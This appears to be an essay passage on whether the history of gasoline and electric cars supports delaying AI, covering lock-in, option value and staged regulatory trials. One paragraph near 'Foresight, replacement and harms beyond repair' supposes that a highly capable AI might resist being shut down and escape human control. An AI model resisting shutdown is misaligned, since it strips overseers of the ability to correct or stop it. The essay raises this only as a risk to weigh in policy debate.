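*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) calculates the harm from acting late, using a model economy with a clean input and a dirty one, which roughly represent non-fossil and fossil energy. In each period, scientists work on improving whichever input is more profitable to improve, and each improvement builds on earlier ones to the same input. If the inputs can easily replace each other and the dirty one starts well ahead, all the scientists work on the dirty one. Its lead grows, and pollution eventually damages the environment beyond recovery.

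A government can prevent this by subsidizing clean research and taxing pollution. If clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes and the government starts early enough, the subsidy can be temporary, because scientists will keep working on clean technology for the profits once it is far enough ahead.

The cost is slow economic growth while clean technology catches up. Acemoglu and colleagues give a formula for how long the economy needs after the switch to achieve the growth that one more period of dirty research would have brought. The figures here use their five-year periods, technical progress of 2 percent a year, and the lower of their two values for how easily clean and dirty inputs replace each other. If dirty technology is twice as productive as clean technology at the switch, catching up takes 15 years. If it is four times as productive, catching up takes 25 years. At 2 percent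 a year, the lead takes about 35 years to grow from double to quadruple, so waiting that long adds a decade of slow growth, in addition to any effect on the climate.

They also express the cost of waiting as a percentage cut in everyone's consumption in every period. The size of the cut depends on how easily clean energy can replace dirty energy and on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed.

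| Correction postponed by | Easy to replace, 0.1% discount | Easy to replace, 1.5% discount | Harder to replace, 0.1% discount | Harder to replace, 1.5% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

A longer wait costs more in every column, but the cost of a ten-year wait ranges from 8.5 percent at one end of the table to 0.04 percent at the other. Much of this roughly 200-fold difference comes from the discount rate, which is largely an ethical choice. We therefore have to care a good deal about people in the next century to safely conclude from this model that late correction is expensive.

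In this model, too, people postpone the correction, not the technology. Everyone in it knows from the start that the dirty input pollutes, so they learn nothing by waiting. The model gives a reason to steer research early, but it doesn't show whether holding a technology back until its harms are known would be a good way to do that.

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) examined whether real firms behave like these scientists, using the patents of 3,412 firms and other patent holders between 1986 and 2005. They counted only inventions valuable enough for someone to have filed them in Europe, Japan and the United States. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean, and patents on combustion engines as dirty.

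They then calculated a separate fuel price for each firm by averaging prices in 25 countries, giving more weight to the countries where the firm had patented most in earlier years. A tax increase in Japan therefore had more effect on the price calculated for a firm that did much of its business there. Hémous (2024), one of the co-authors, explains this method in his slides *Green Innovation*.

A firm facing a 10 percent higher fuel price filed about 10 percent more clean patents the next year and about 6 percent fewer combustion patents. A firm with a 10 percent larger stock of combustion patents went on to file about 5 percent more of them, and a firm with a 10 percent larger stock of clean patents filed 3 to 4 percent more clean ones. Firms also tended to follow what other companies were inventing in the countries where their own researchers worked. This path dependence in firms' research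 supports the assumption that Acemoglu and colleagues built into their model.

Firms with more combustion-engine patents also filed slightly more clean-car patents, but the effect on further combustion patents was about four times as strong. Higher fuel prices had no clear effect on patents for more economical combustion engines, so some of the response to expensive gasoline may have gone into improving the old technology.

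These are statistical associations, and something else, such as growing public concern about the climate, could have raised both fuel taxes and clean patenting. Aghion and colleagues checked this with electricity prices. That concern should have raised electricity prices too, but higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents, as one would expect if firms were responding to running costs. The result for clean patents is less solid than the result for dirty ones, because it lost statistical significance under one of the alternative methods they tried.

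Even a carmaker that wanted to give up gasoline had to choose a replacement. Dugoua and Dumas (2023), in *Global Coordination Challenges in the Transition to Clean Technology*, describe the choice between batteries and hydrogen fuel cells as a game in which each company's best move depended on what the others did. Fuel cells needed hydrogen pipelines and filling stations, and batteries needed fast chargers. Half of all pairs of carmakers also shared a supplier. While nobody knew which technology would win, building more gasoline cars was the safe choice. Around 2005, the prevailing view was that fuel cells would take the market for long-range cars. Governments couldn't settle the matter, because until about 2010 different countries were backing different technologies.

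Batteries won mainly because the electronics industry had been improving them for its own purposes. Cowan and Hulten list a technical breakthrough among the things that can end a technology's dominance, and this one came mostly from outside the car industry. Carmakers' fuel-cell patents fell sharply after 2007, while their battery patents rose sharply. The breakthrough also surprised researchers. Marletto (2011), in *Structure, agency and change in the car regime*, concluded from the literature that established carmakers would probably keep control with hybrids, and treated an electric-car system led by battery producers and power companies as a secondary possibility. The Chinese company BYD, which began by making rechargeable batteries, is now one of the world's largest makers of electric cars.

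### Leaded gasoline and the ozone layer

People have reversed some harmful choices much more completely. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in 1921 that adding a lead compound to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 several workers at a plant making the additive died of lead poisoning. A committee appointed by the US surgeon general nevertheless found no good reason to ban leaded gasoline, which became standard almost everywhere.

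The United States began reducing the lead in gasoline in the 1970s and banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Americans' blood lead levels fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and production of CFCs has since almost ended.

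Phasing out leaded gasoline and CFCs was easier than replacing the gasoline car because each change affected one ingredient and left the rest of the system alone. Drivers who switched to unleaded fuel kept their cars and filling stations, and people could use a refrigerator with a different coolant just as before. Some of the companies involved also had something to gain. American carmakers needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters, which they began fitting in 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants. The few chemical companies that made most CFCs could sell the substitutes. Refiners could not take the carbon out of gasoline in the same way, because burning it supplies much of the energy that moves the car.

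The harms from leaded fuel and ozone-depleting CFCs were both slow to correct. Lead was known to be poisonous from the start, yet the United States took more than 70 years to remove it from road fuel. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down.

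### Electric cars today, and what 1900 could have changed

The shift from gasoline to electric cars is now well under way. In its *Global EV Outlook 2025*, the International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million electric cars sold in 2024, over a fifth of all new cars, and forecast that the share would exceed a quarter in 2025. (These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also burn gasoline.) The share in 2024 was almost half in China and about a tenth in the United States. But people keep cars for many years, and at the end of 2024, 45 years after the Charney report, only about 4 percent of the cars on the world's roads were electric.

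Cars' share of recent emissions gives a rough sense of how much choosing electric cars in 1900 would have helped. The International Energy Agency puts cars and vans at about 10 percent of energy-related emissions in recent years, so if they all ran without emissions, the world would emit roughly a tenth less carbon dioxide each year. Aghion and colleagues give a higher figure, 16.5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2009, but it covers all road transport, including trucks and buses.

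A realistic figure would be lower, since power stations have burned a lot of coal. Bakker gives a saving of 60 percent per car for Taalbi and Nielsen's early-grid scenario. If that saving applied worldwide, today's emissions would be about 6 percent lower. The reduction could be larger if a century of selling electric cars had produced good batteries decades sooner, and trucks and power grids had used them too.

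## How far the car case applies to AI

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the version of the car story closest to the argument for delay. He contrasts gasoline cars with leaded fuel and CFCs, which governments replaced once the harm was clear. People have known for decades that gasoline cars pollute more than electric ones (he cites a 1954 source), but drivers began switching in large numbers only recently.

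His other example is nuclear power. After the Second World War, engineers could build reactors that used heavy water or ordinary "light" water. Heavy-water reactors cost less to run at first and were probably safer. But light-water reactors went into nuclear submarines, and private companies then built power stations with similar reactors, except in Canada. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in the 1970s, light-water reactors were widespread and the other designs lagged behind. Gans concludes that once one technology takes the lead, switching away from it can be costly if harm appears later.

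He doesn't recommend waiting, though. In his model, making companies liable for harm works better than banning a technology unless the harm is very large. It can also be better to put more research into the leading technology, so that it becomes useful enough to outweigh its harm. That result assumes the harm stays the same size as the technology improves, which is doubtful for AI, because a more capable AI system can usually do more damage.

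Other writers use the history of transport to argue for earlier regulation. Freewheeling points out that Victorian railway companies knew better signals and brakes would prevent most crashes, but put off paying for them until Parliament made them compulsory after a collision at Armagh killed 88 people in 1889. The commentary also praises Japan, which has banned residential parking on the street since 1962. The Japanese own more cars per head than the British, but people in Tokyo make 88 percent of their journeys by public transport. Freewheeling also argues that nobody can stop people from using something as useful as a car or a chatbot, so it recommends regulating the technology as it spreads.

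In 2019 Xie, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, compared algorithms to engines and hoped that AI law would not have to wait for a record number of accidents, as British traffic law did. Some comparisons with cars don't depend on the history of cars, electric or otherwise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in June 2026 that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026), which was a way of asking for the option to slow down.

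### Matching the parts

None of these writers fully explains what in AI corresponds to the gasoline car, the electric car and the missing power grid. There are at least two ways to match them, one based on explainability and the other on research into computer hardware.

| In the car story | Explainability version | Hardware version |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline car | Large models whose workings nobody can read | The transformer, the design behind today's large language models |
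| Electric car | Systems that people can inspect | Rival designs |
| Missing power grid | Explainability methods and regulators | Chips and software that suit the rivals |
| Harm found late | Faults that stay hidden inside the model | Weaknesses that appear once everyone depends on transformers |

The electric-car analogy fits the explainability version of the argument poorly. Anyone with enough money could buy an electric car in 1900, but nobody now sells an inspectable AI system that can draft a contract or repair a computer program as well as a large language model can. Inspectable AI does exist for narrow jobs. A bank can score loan applicants with a short formula that adds points for income and subtracts them for debts, and it can show each applicant the calculation. Xie expected simpler methods to keep working alongside neural networks (the webs of adjustable numbers that make up large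 models), much as different engines coexisted for decades.

The closest AI equivalent to the electric car is a proposal. *Data-Driven Variational Basis Learning Beyond Neural Networks* (2026) outlines a language model that doesn't use a neural network. Training would break down into smaller problems, some with exact solutions, which would give engineers clearer signs of what had gone wrong. The model would also be harder to train on very large collections of text, partly because today's chips and software strongly favor neural networks. Car buyers in 1900 could choose between machines that already worked, but for advanced AI, someone would have to invent the equivalent of the electric car during the delay, as well as build the equivalent of the grid.

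The grid is also a poor match. Power lines helped electric cars and did very little for gasoline cars, whereas a method for explaining what a large model does helps the large model. Such a method, if it works, is more like an exhaust filter, because it removes the reason to switch. Regulators could favor either kind of system. A law requiring a true explanation of every loan refusal would favor the bank's short formula, while a licensing system designed around tests for current models would favor those models.

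Unlike exhaust, opacity does no damage by itself. A model that nobody can understand might be right about every loan, but its opacity makes any faults harder to find and fix. It is therefore more like a car with its hood welded shut than a car that pollutes.

Calling one car the clean one also depends heavily on hindsight. In Gans's model, both technologies start with the same chance of being harmful, and nobody knows which one will turn out to be harmful. People are in roughly the same position with AI. An inspectable system could still put people out of work or help a criminal, even though everyone could see exactly how it did so.

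### Moving the grid or moving the car

Taalbi and Nielsen's simulation gave the carmakers of 1902 the electricity supply of 1917 or 1922, so the grid came earlier. An argument for delaying AI needs the opposite change, in which the cars come later and the grid develops on its historical schedule.

Delaying the car sometimes has the same effect as building the grid earlier. Suppose the grid will be good enough in 1922 whatever happens to cars, because utilities are building it for lamps, trolleys and factories. Buyers of the first cars in 1922 would then find the power lines already there, just as they would have in 1902 with an early grid.

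Now suppose the grid grows only because people drive electric cars, and becomes good enough 20 years after the first ones go on sale. If the cars arrive in 1922, the grid isn't ready until 1942, so buyers in 1922 face the same choice they would have faced two decades earlier.

Most real infrastructure lies in between. If each year of delay also sets the infrastructure back by a fraction *f* of a year, a delay of *D* years closes the gap by *D* × (1 − *f*) years. Closing a 20-year gap therefore takes a 20-year delay when *f* is 0 and a 40-year delay when *f* is one half, and no delay can close it when *f* is 1.

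Electric cars needed power lines, which were built mainly for other customers. Taalbi and Nielsen found that paved roads helped electric cars too, but those were built largely because motorists lobbied for them and paid fuel taxes. Postponing the car would therefore have postponed many of the roads. A later start might have improved the prospects of gasoline cars as well as electric ones, because oil companies already had a national distribution network and engine builders had customers who wanted gasoline engines for boats and farm machinery.

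Britain did delay the car, though not for this purpose. According to Xie, the Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour, and 2 in towns, after lobbying by people with interests in railways and horse-drawn transport. A man with a red flag had to walk in front of any vehicle pulling several wagons. Parliament did not raise the limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896, a decade after Karl Benz patented his gasoline car in Germany.

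Gasoline still won in Britain, where, by Foreman-Peck's count, an even larger share of new manufacturers chose it than in the United States, and London's electricity supply still lagged far behind Berlin's. This is a weak test, since British firms could copy foreign cars, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic for a delay in which nobody hurries to build the grid.

How far the car case applies to AI depends on which parts of safety governance would grow during a delay. The history of transport suggests that law grows mostly with use. Britain abolished its speed limit in 1930 and brought one back for built-up areas four years later, after a record 7,343 road deaths. Parliament made continuous brakes compulsory on passenger trains only after the Armagh rail disaster of 1889. If AI law also develops only after accidents, *f* is close to 1 for law, and a delay achieves little there.

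Other parts don't have to wait. Researchers can study existing models while work on larger ones stops, and governments can train inspectors. When *f* is 0, society learns about harms simply as time passes, which is the assumption Gans attributes to Acemoglu and Lensman.

The most direct lesson from the simulation is to build the grid sooner, which a government can do without delaying the technology. For AI, this could mean paying for test laboratories and regulators now. Gans would fund research on AI designs that nobody is currently developing, so that a regulator has an alternative if the leading design turns out to be harmful. He would also reform institutions and infrastructure to make AI easier to abandon.

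A supporter of delay can reply that money can't speed up every part of governance, since inspectors need years of experience and courts need cases to decide. If governance is already developing as fast as it can, postponing AI is the only way left to have governance ready first. That may be true, but it depends on how quickly governments can work, which we can't learn from the car case.

### Foresight, replacement and harms beyond repair

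Nobody in 1900 could have delayed cars for the sake of the climate, because nobody yet connected the two. A government would have needed another reason, such as the dust that worried the British royal commission, and it would have lifted the restriction once the roads were tarred.

With AI, people name the harms in advance, as do the companies that build it. Clark, quoted in Willison (2025), imagines Ford warning a customer that its car might decide to run over crowds and calling this a long-term research challenge. In 2024 Gans listed harms that were already visible, including faked recordings, surveillance and students handing in machine-written work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation.

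Legislators today already know that AI can help hackers, whereas legislators in 1900 didn't know that cars would harm the climate. This difference weakens the analogy, but it gives today's legislators a reason to act that their predecessors didn't have. Still, naming a harm is much easier than measuring it, and people can worry about the wrong things, as the royal commission did. The true counterpart of the climate harm would be one that nobody has listed, so a delay designed around the listed harms would address it only by luck.

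Software is also easier to replace than roads and refineries. A company that rents a language model can often change suppliers by editing a few lines of code. According to the survey *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), researchers can convert some trained transformers to another design without retraining them from scratch, which is a bit like replacing a gasoline car's engine with an electric motor and keeping the rest of the car.

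But people's dependence on software can be hard to undo even when the code is easy to change. Gans gives the example of social media, which many people now believe harms children's mental health. The platforms are so widespread that no simple rule would fix the problem. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the copies stay on other people's computers after the developer withdraws it.

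Some feared harms from AI could not be undone. The nearest equivalent in the car case is carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries after a car is scrapped. But unlike a gasoline car, an AI system far more capable than people might resist being shut down. If people lost control of such a system, they might not have several decades to correct the mistake.

Lock-in hardly matters in that scenario, because the first such system anyone builds could lead to disaster, even before any infrastructure has been built around it. This may be the best reason to delay AI, and it doesn't depend on the electric-car analogy.

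### Lock-in among AI designs

The hardware version of the analogy has better evidence. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, splits text into small pieces called tokens and compares them with one another. It does this by multiplying large grids of numbers, which graphics chips do very fast because video games need similar arithmetic.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for the way available chips influence which research ideas succeed. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies her argument to transformers. A design that trains efficiently on existing chips attracts money, better software and larger trials, which improve it further, until its lead looks inevitable. Gasoline cars and filling stations reinforced each other similarly. Transformers could use chips already being made for games, much as cars could use the cheap gasoline left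 over from making kerosene. *The Giant Hippocampus* concedes that the hardware lottery doesn't prove the losing designs were better.

The handicap can be large. A graph neural network passes information along particular links, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule, while a transformer treats every item as linked to every other. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that graph networks train orders of magnitude more slowly than transformers on current hardware, because chips handle the transformer's dense, regular arithmetic much better. New chips may not change this, just as more brands of gasoline pump would not have helped the electric car. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a growing range of data-center chips from companies such as AMD, Intel and Amazon, but also a good deal of research on chips built specifically for transformers.

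Research topics have narrowed too. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the diversity of AI papers had stopped growing, and that work involving private companies was less varied and more influential than academic work. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked papers at five venues from 2017 to 2025. At one venue, the number of papers about large language models rose sharply after 2022, to roughly 445 in 2025, while older topics in language research stayed flat or stopped growing.

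*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how much terminology differs between papers in the same field. The differences shrank almost steadily in computer science but barely changed in physics and mathematics. Companies have also converged. Google DeepMind spent years on game-playing systems and learning in simulations, then turned to language models after ChatGPT's release, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

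These counts group papers by topic, and papers on a popular topic can cover a variety of designs. For example, a paper about replacing the transformer inside a language model still counts as a paper about language models.

Researchers still try rivals to the transformer. The transformer compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation because a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Many newer designs avoid this. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* reports that in October 2025, none of the ten highest-scoring models on a public chatbot leaderboard was known to use one of these designs, even in part, though companies don't always disclose how their models work. Hybrids of the transformer and its rivals have become popular on phones and other small devices, which have little memory and power. This could be the kind of niche market that Cowan and Hulten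 thought might let a rival technology grow.

The same survey gives two explanations for why transformers dominate the top of the market. Switching to another architecture is hard because so many tools already exist for transformers. Transformers may also dominate partly because they are better, since their rivals share most of their theoretical limits and have additional ones.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) is further evidence that merit matters. It retested 20 proposed changes to the transformer in models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and most of the claimed improvements did not carry over. To check whether the choice of chip affected the results, the researchers retrained the unmodified model on another brand of chip. They didn't repeat this for the 20 modified versions, which would have cost about as much as the original experiment, so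 hardware could still explain some of the failures. The changes also kept the basic transformer design, which makes them more like better gasoline engines than like electric cars.

Even if a rival design overtook the transformer, AI might not become more explainable. Most of the designs in *Challenging Quadratic Attention* are also neural networks, and their inventors wanted them to run efficiently. The best-supported part of the car analogy therefore provides little evidence about whether people will be able to inspect AI.

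Lock-in also affects which kind of delay would help. If governments stopped the training of larger models, companies could keep adopting the current ones, and the transformer's lead in tools and trained staff would grow. In Arthur's model, that makes a later switch more expensive. A capability limit on every design could have the opposite effect by holding transformers at the limit while rival designs caught up, though someone would still have to pay to develop those rivals.

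### Choosing cases by how they end

People cite the gasoline car in this debate because its adoption turned out badly. A case chosen for that reason can show that early choices sometimes cause lasting harm, but not how often. To estimate how often, someone would have to count all the technologies that people adopted quickly, including those they never regretted.

Opponents of delay choose their cases the same way. A 2023 commentary in RealClearMarkets supposes that people who fear AI would have wanted to ban cars in 1908 "until they are safe", although the modern seat belt took trial and error to develop. AEI, an American think tank, treats the red flag laws as a warning against regulating new kinds of AI on the basis of old fears. The R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that driverless cars are far safer than human drivers and that excessive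 caution about them fills an "invisible graveyard".

The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) uses electric cars to argue that people can stop AI. A fleet of electric taxis appeared in London in 1897 and was gone within two years. But the taxis were expensive, unreliable and slower than horses, so their failure doesn't show that people can stop a popular product. His examples of asbestos and thalidomide are better, because people were buying both when governments intervened.

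Even economists who look at many technologies disagree about whether the benefits usually outweigh the costs. According to Gans, most of them think they do, but Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in a 2023 book that the costs have been greater more often than not. Even if economists settled this, we still wouldn't know how many of the harms a delay would have prevented.

The car case gives governments a reason to keep alternatives viable and to build what those alternatives need before one technology is far ahead. It gives much less support for holding back the leading technology. Britain, the only country in the case that did so, ended up with gasoline cars like everyone else.

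## Waiting to learn versus learning by use

The case for delay assumes that people will know more about AI's harms after the wait than before it. Economists have studied such delays since the 1970s, at first to decide whether governments should allow building on wild land. In their analysis, the case for waiting depends on whether people can undo a step and whether they can learn about its effects without taking it.

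### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed irreversible decisions. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the problem with a tract of land that a government can develop now, develop later or preserve. Next year the government will know more about what the land is worth undeveloped. If it waits, it can use that knowledge to decide whether to build, but if it builds now, the knowledge will come too late to use.

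The gain from keeping the choice open is called option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses it because the analyst replaces the uncertain future with its average and decides everything today. Fisher concedes that this approach may seem irrational and that he has used it himself.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose adopting AI is irreversible and yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, with a 30 percent chance that it also does 50 units of harm in the second. Researchers will find out whether the harm is real before the second period begins, regardless of what anyone does in the first.

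- Adopt now: 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5
- Wait, then adopt only if AI proves safe: 0.7 × 10 = 7

An analyst who ignores what she will learn later would value waiting at 0, because on today's information adopting in the second period yields 10 − 15 = −5, and she wouldn't plan to do it. She would compare this 0 with the 5 from adopting now and adopt at once. The 7 units she overlooked are the option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax that the analyst should subtract from the value of acting early to compare the two options correctly.

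Irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to delay, as Arrow and Fisher pointed out. If the chance of harm in the example is below 25 percent, adopting at once is the better choice. If it is above 40 percent, even an analyst who ignores option value would refuse to adopt. Option value changes the decision only between those two figures, so a supporter of delay has to address how likely the harm is.

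Reversibility matters even more. If people can drop AI as soon as they learn that it is harmful, adopting at once yields 10 in the first period and an average of 7 in the second, for a total of 17. Waiting still yields only 7, because it gives up the 10 from the first period. If there is an even chance that people can drop AI, adopting at once yields 11 on average. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance that they cannot drop it is higher than five in six.

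Fisher and Hanemann call it unrealistic to suppose that information arrives automatically with time, since somebody usually has to pay for research. In the example, waiting while nobody does the research is worth 0, less than adopting at once.

### When only use reveals the harm

Sam Altman told an interviewer that AI's risks are real but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote him in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* to illustrate how uncertain the risks are. If he is right that learning to address the risks requires releasing products, the argument for waiting is much weaker.

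The economist A. Myrick Freeman raised the same difficulty about land in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with him that if people can learn the consequences of development only by developing, the case for some development is stronger. For example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. But they thought most environmental questions could be studied without development. Biologists, for instance, can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land.

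They left open two empirical questions that also apply to AI: whether people can get the information only by going ahead, and how far they have to go to get it.

Suppose that in the example only use reveals whether AI is harmful. Waiting is now worth 0, because the second period begins with the same ignorance as the first. Full adoption is still worth 5. A third option is an irreversible trial at one-tenth scale, which yields 1 in the first period. If AI proves safe, everyone then adopts it, which adds 7 on average. If it proves harmful, people keep a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, which subtracts 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average. The trial is therefore worth 6.8 in total.

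| | Wait | Adopt fully | Trial at one-tenth scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, research reveals the harm | 7 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Irreversible, only use reveals the harm | 0 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Reversible, research reveals the harm | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| Reversible, only use reveals the harm | 0 | 17 | 8 |

A government that can't reverse adoption and doesn't know how the harm will be discovered has good reason to prefer the trial. The trial would leave it at most 0.2 worse off than if it had waited, while waiting could leave it 6.8 worse off than if it had run the trial.

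These figures hold only if the trial always reveals any harm. A trial that can miss the harm is worth less, because people may take a clean result as proof of safety and expand adoption. A one-tenth trial is better than immediate full adoption only if it would detect the harm more than five times in six. Research done during a wait has to meet the same standard.

### Slow adoption, fast adoption and a speed limit

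Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster exposes the flaw at a random date, and the sectors using the technology start to suffer damage. Some of them can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that the flaw doesn't exist.

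In their numerical example, the chance of a flaw starts at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A flaw takes 20 years on average to become apparent, half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times what a sector produces. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

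In the model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, unless the damage it does is small relative to what it produces. The damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement also makes it more dangerous. And when the eventual gains are enormous, a delay of a few years sacrifices little by comparison. If the damage is relatively small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

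Some of the 40 years comes from the assumption that the two technologies start out equally productive. Early adopters would therefore take a risk for almost no gain, and under the formula no sector adopts for the first 18 years. If the new technology started out 50 percent more productive, about 12 percent of sectors would adopt it at once and the rest would follow within 29 years. That is still slow, but the 40 years is not a forecast for people who already find AI useful.

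In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Their result therefore supports slower adoption while development continues, and doesn't address a pause in training. They suggest taxing use according to the danger in each sector. If that is too hard, they would let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of high-risk ones until the chance of disaster has fallen far enough.

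In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people discover a flaw in the technology at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does. They defend this as a reasonable simplification because people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave that for future work.

Gans makes the opposite assumption, that regulators learn about AI's harms through its use. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so the regulator learns nothing if there is no adoption.

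If she can also reverse adoption, the model favors speed. Take a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 50 again, but let the harm strike in both periods, as it does in Gans's model. A regulator who can't learn anything should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. One who learns from use should adopt it fully at any chance up to 33 percent, because she risks one bad period to find out whether the next will be good. (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in this formula where its own derivation gives a plus. The 33 percent uses the plus and counts both periods equally.)

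Irreversibility makes the advice less extreme. A regulator who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere has a reason to hold some back until she knows more, while one who would have adopted none may want to try a little. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, therefore goes too far in concluding that there is "no reason to delay" when only real-world use can reveal harm. Gans himself wrote in a guest article for Business & Finance that a pause "may indeed be advisable", though he wanted the fears behind it to be based on more than speculation.

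Gans's assumption makes small trials much less valuable. If a one-tenth trial has only a one in ten chance of catching the harm, a trial that finds none lowers the chance of harm from 30 percent to just under 28. That is still too high to justify expanding, so AI stays at one-tenth scale and the trial in the running example is worth 0.5 instead of 6.8. The best choice is then to adopt about 92 percent at once, which is worth only slightly more than adopting everything.

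Gans also considers a case in which a laboratory can find the harm at a fixed rate, however few people use AI. If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who is optimistic about AI should then delay some of it, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. Laboratory learning gives her no reason to change her plans if adoption is reversible. Gans therefore disagrees with them because of what he assumes about how people discover AI's dangers, not because he thinks AI is less dangerous. That assumption matters more when adoption is irreversible.

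*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. People learn more as a company scales up a technology and as time passes, and some side effects become visible only after both. Scaling up is irreversible. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it bears less of the harm to society or keeps more of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

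Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale the technology by a given date, and each later cap depends on what people have learned by then. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes. They prove that this rule gives society the best worst-case result across everything the company might know or prefer under their assumptions.

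The proof relies on the company being less cautious than society. If the company stops short of the cap, it must expect to gain by holding back, perhaps because it has seen something worrying. Society then gains from that restraint too, so the regulator should leave the company free to hold back. The cap covers the opposite case, in which the company wants to go faster than society should allow.

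They also prove that, if the number of technology levels is finite, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon partway through. This matters for a delay because a company that expects the regulator to back down may act to make her do so.

Neither proof shows how fast is too fast. To set the cap, the regulator must work out how quickly she would scale the technology if she ran it herself. That depends on how much people learn from time and how much from scale, and Gans differs from Acemoglu and Lensman on this point. If people learn very little from time, an adaptive limit could be quite loose. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

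They write that, with hindsight, the 2023 letter's call for a pause seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The second reason is a fair argument for learning by use. The first is weaker, since a few years without harm are weak evidence against a danger that takes decades to appear. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, three years without a disaster lower the chance of a flaw only from 20 percent to about 18 percent.

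### Trials in stages

Guerreiro and colleagues turn the small trial into a general policy. For each new AI system, the regulator decides whether to allow its release or require a test on a limited group of users. After a test, the regulator decides from the results whether to approve a wider release or withdraw the system.

They prefer a required test to a tax on harm because developers and regulators disagree about the risks, and a regulator can't see what a developer believes. A tax that would restrain a worried developer may have little effect on one who expects no harm, while a required test works on both. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which covers a simpler version of the speed-limit problem, also recommends a hard quota on experiments, combined with a fixed tax on risky research.

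Fisher and Hanemann left the question of how large the test has to be to evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues write the chance of learning something as (*m*/*k*)^*a*, where *m* is the number of testers, *k* is the number that would make the answer certain, and *a* is a number below 1. When *a* is close to 0, a handful of testers reveals nearly everything. When *a* is close to 1 and *k* is the whole population, the formula comes close to Gans's assumption. If *a* is one half, a trial on a tenth of the population has a five-in-six chance of catching the harm only if about 14 percent of the population would be enough for certainty. Nobody has measured *a* or *k* for AI, and they probably differ greatly from one harm to another.

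Other industries already work this way. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority started letting firms test financial products on a limited number of customers, an arrangement regulators call a sandbox. More than 50 regulators have since done something similar. The United States and Germany run test programs for self-driving cars. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their work, many listeners doubted that an AI company would hold back a product to learn about its risks. The researchers now cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example.

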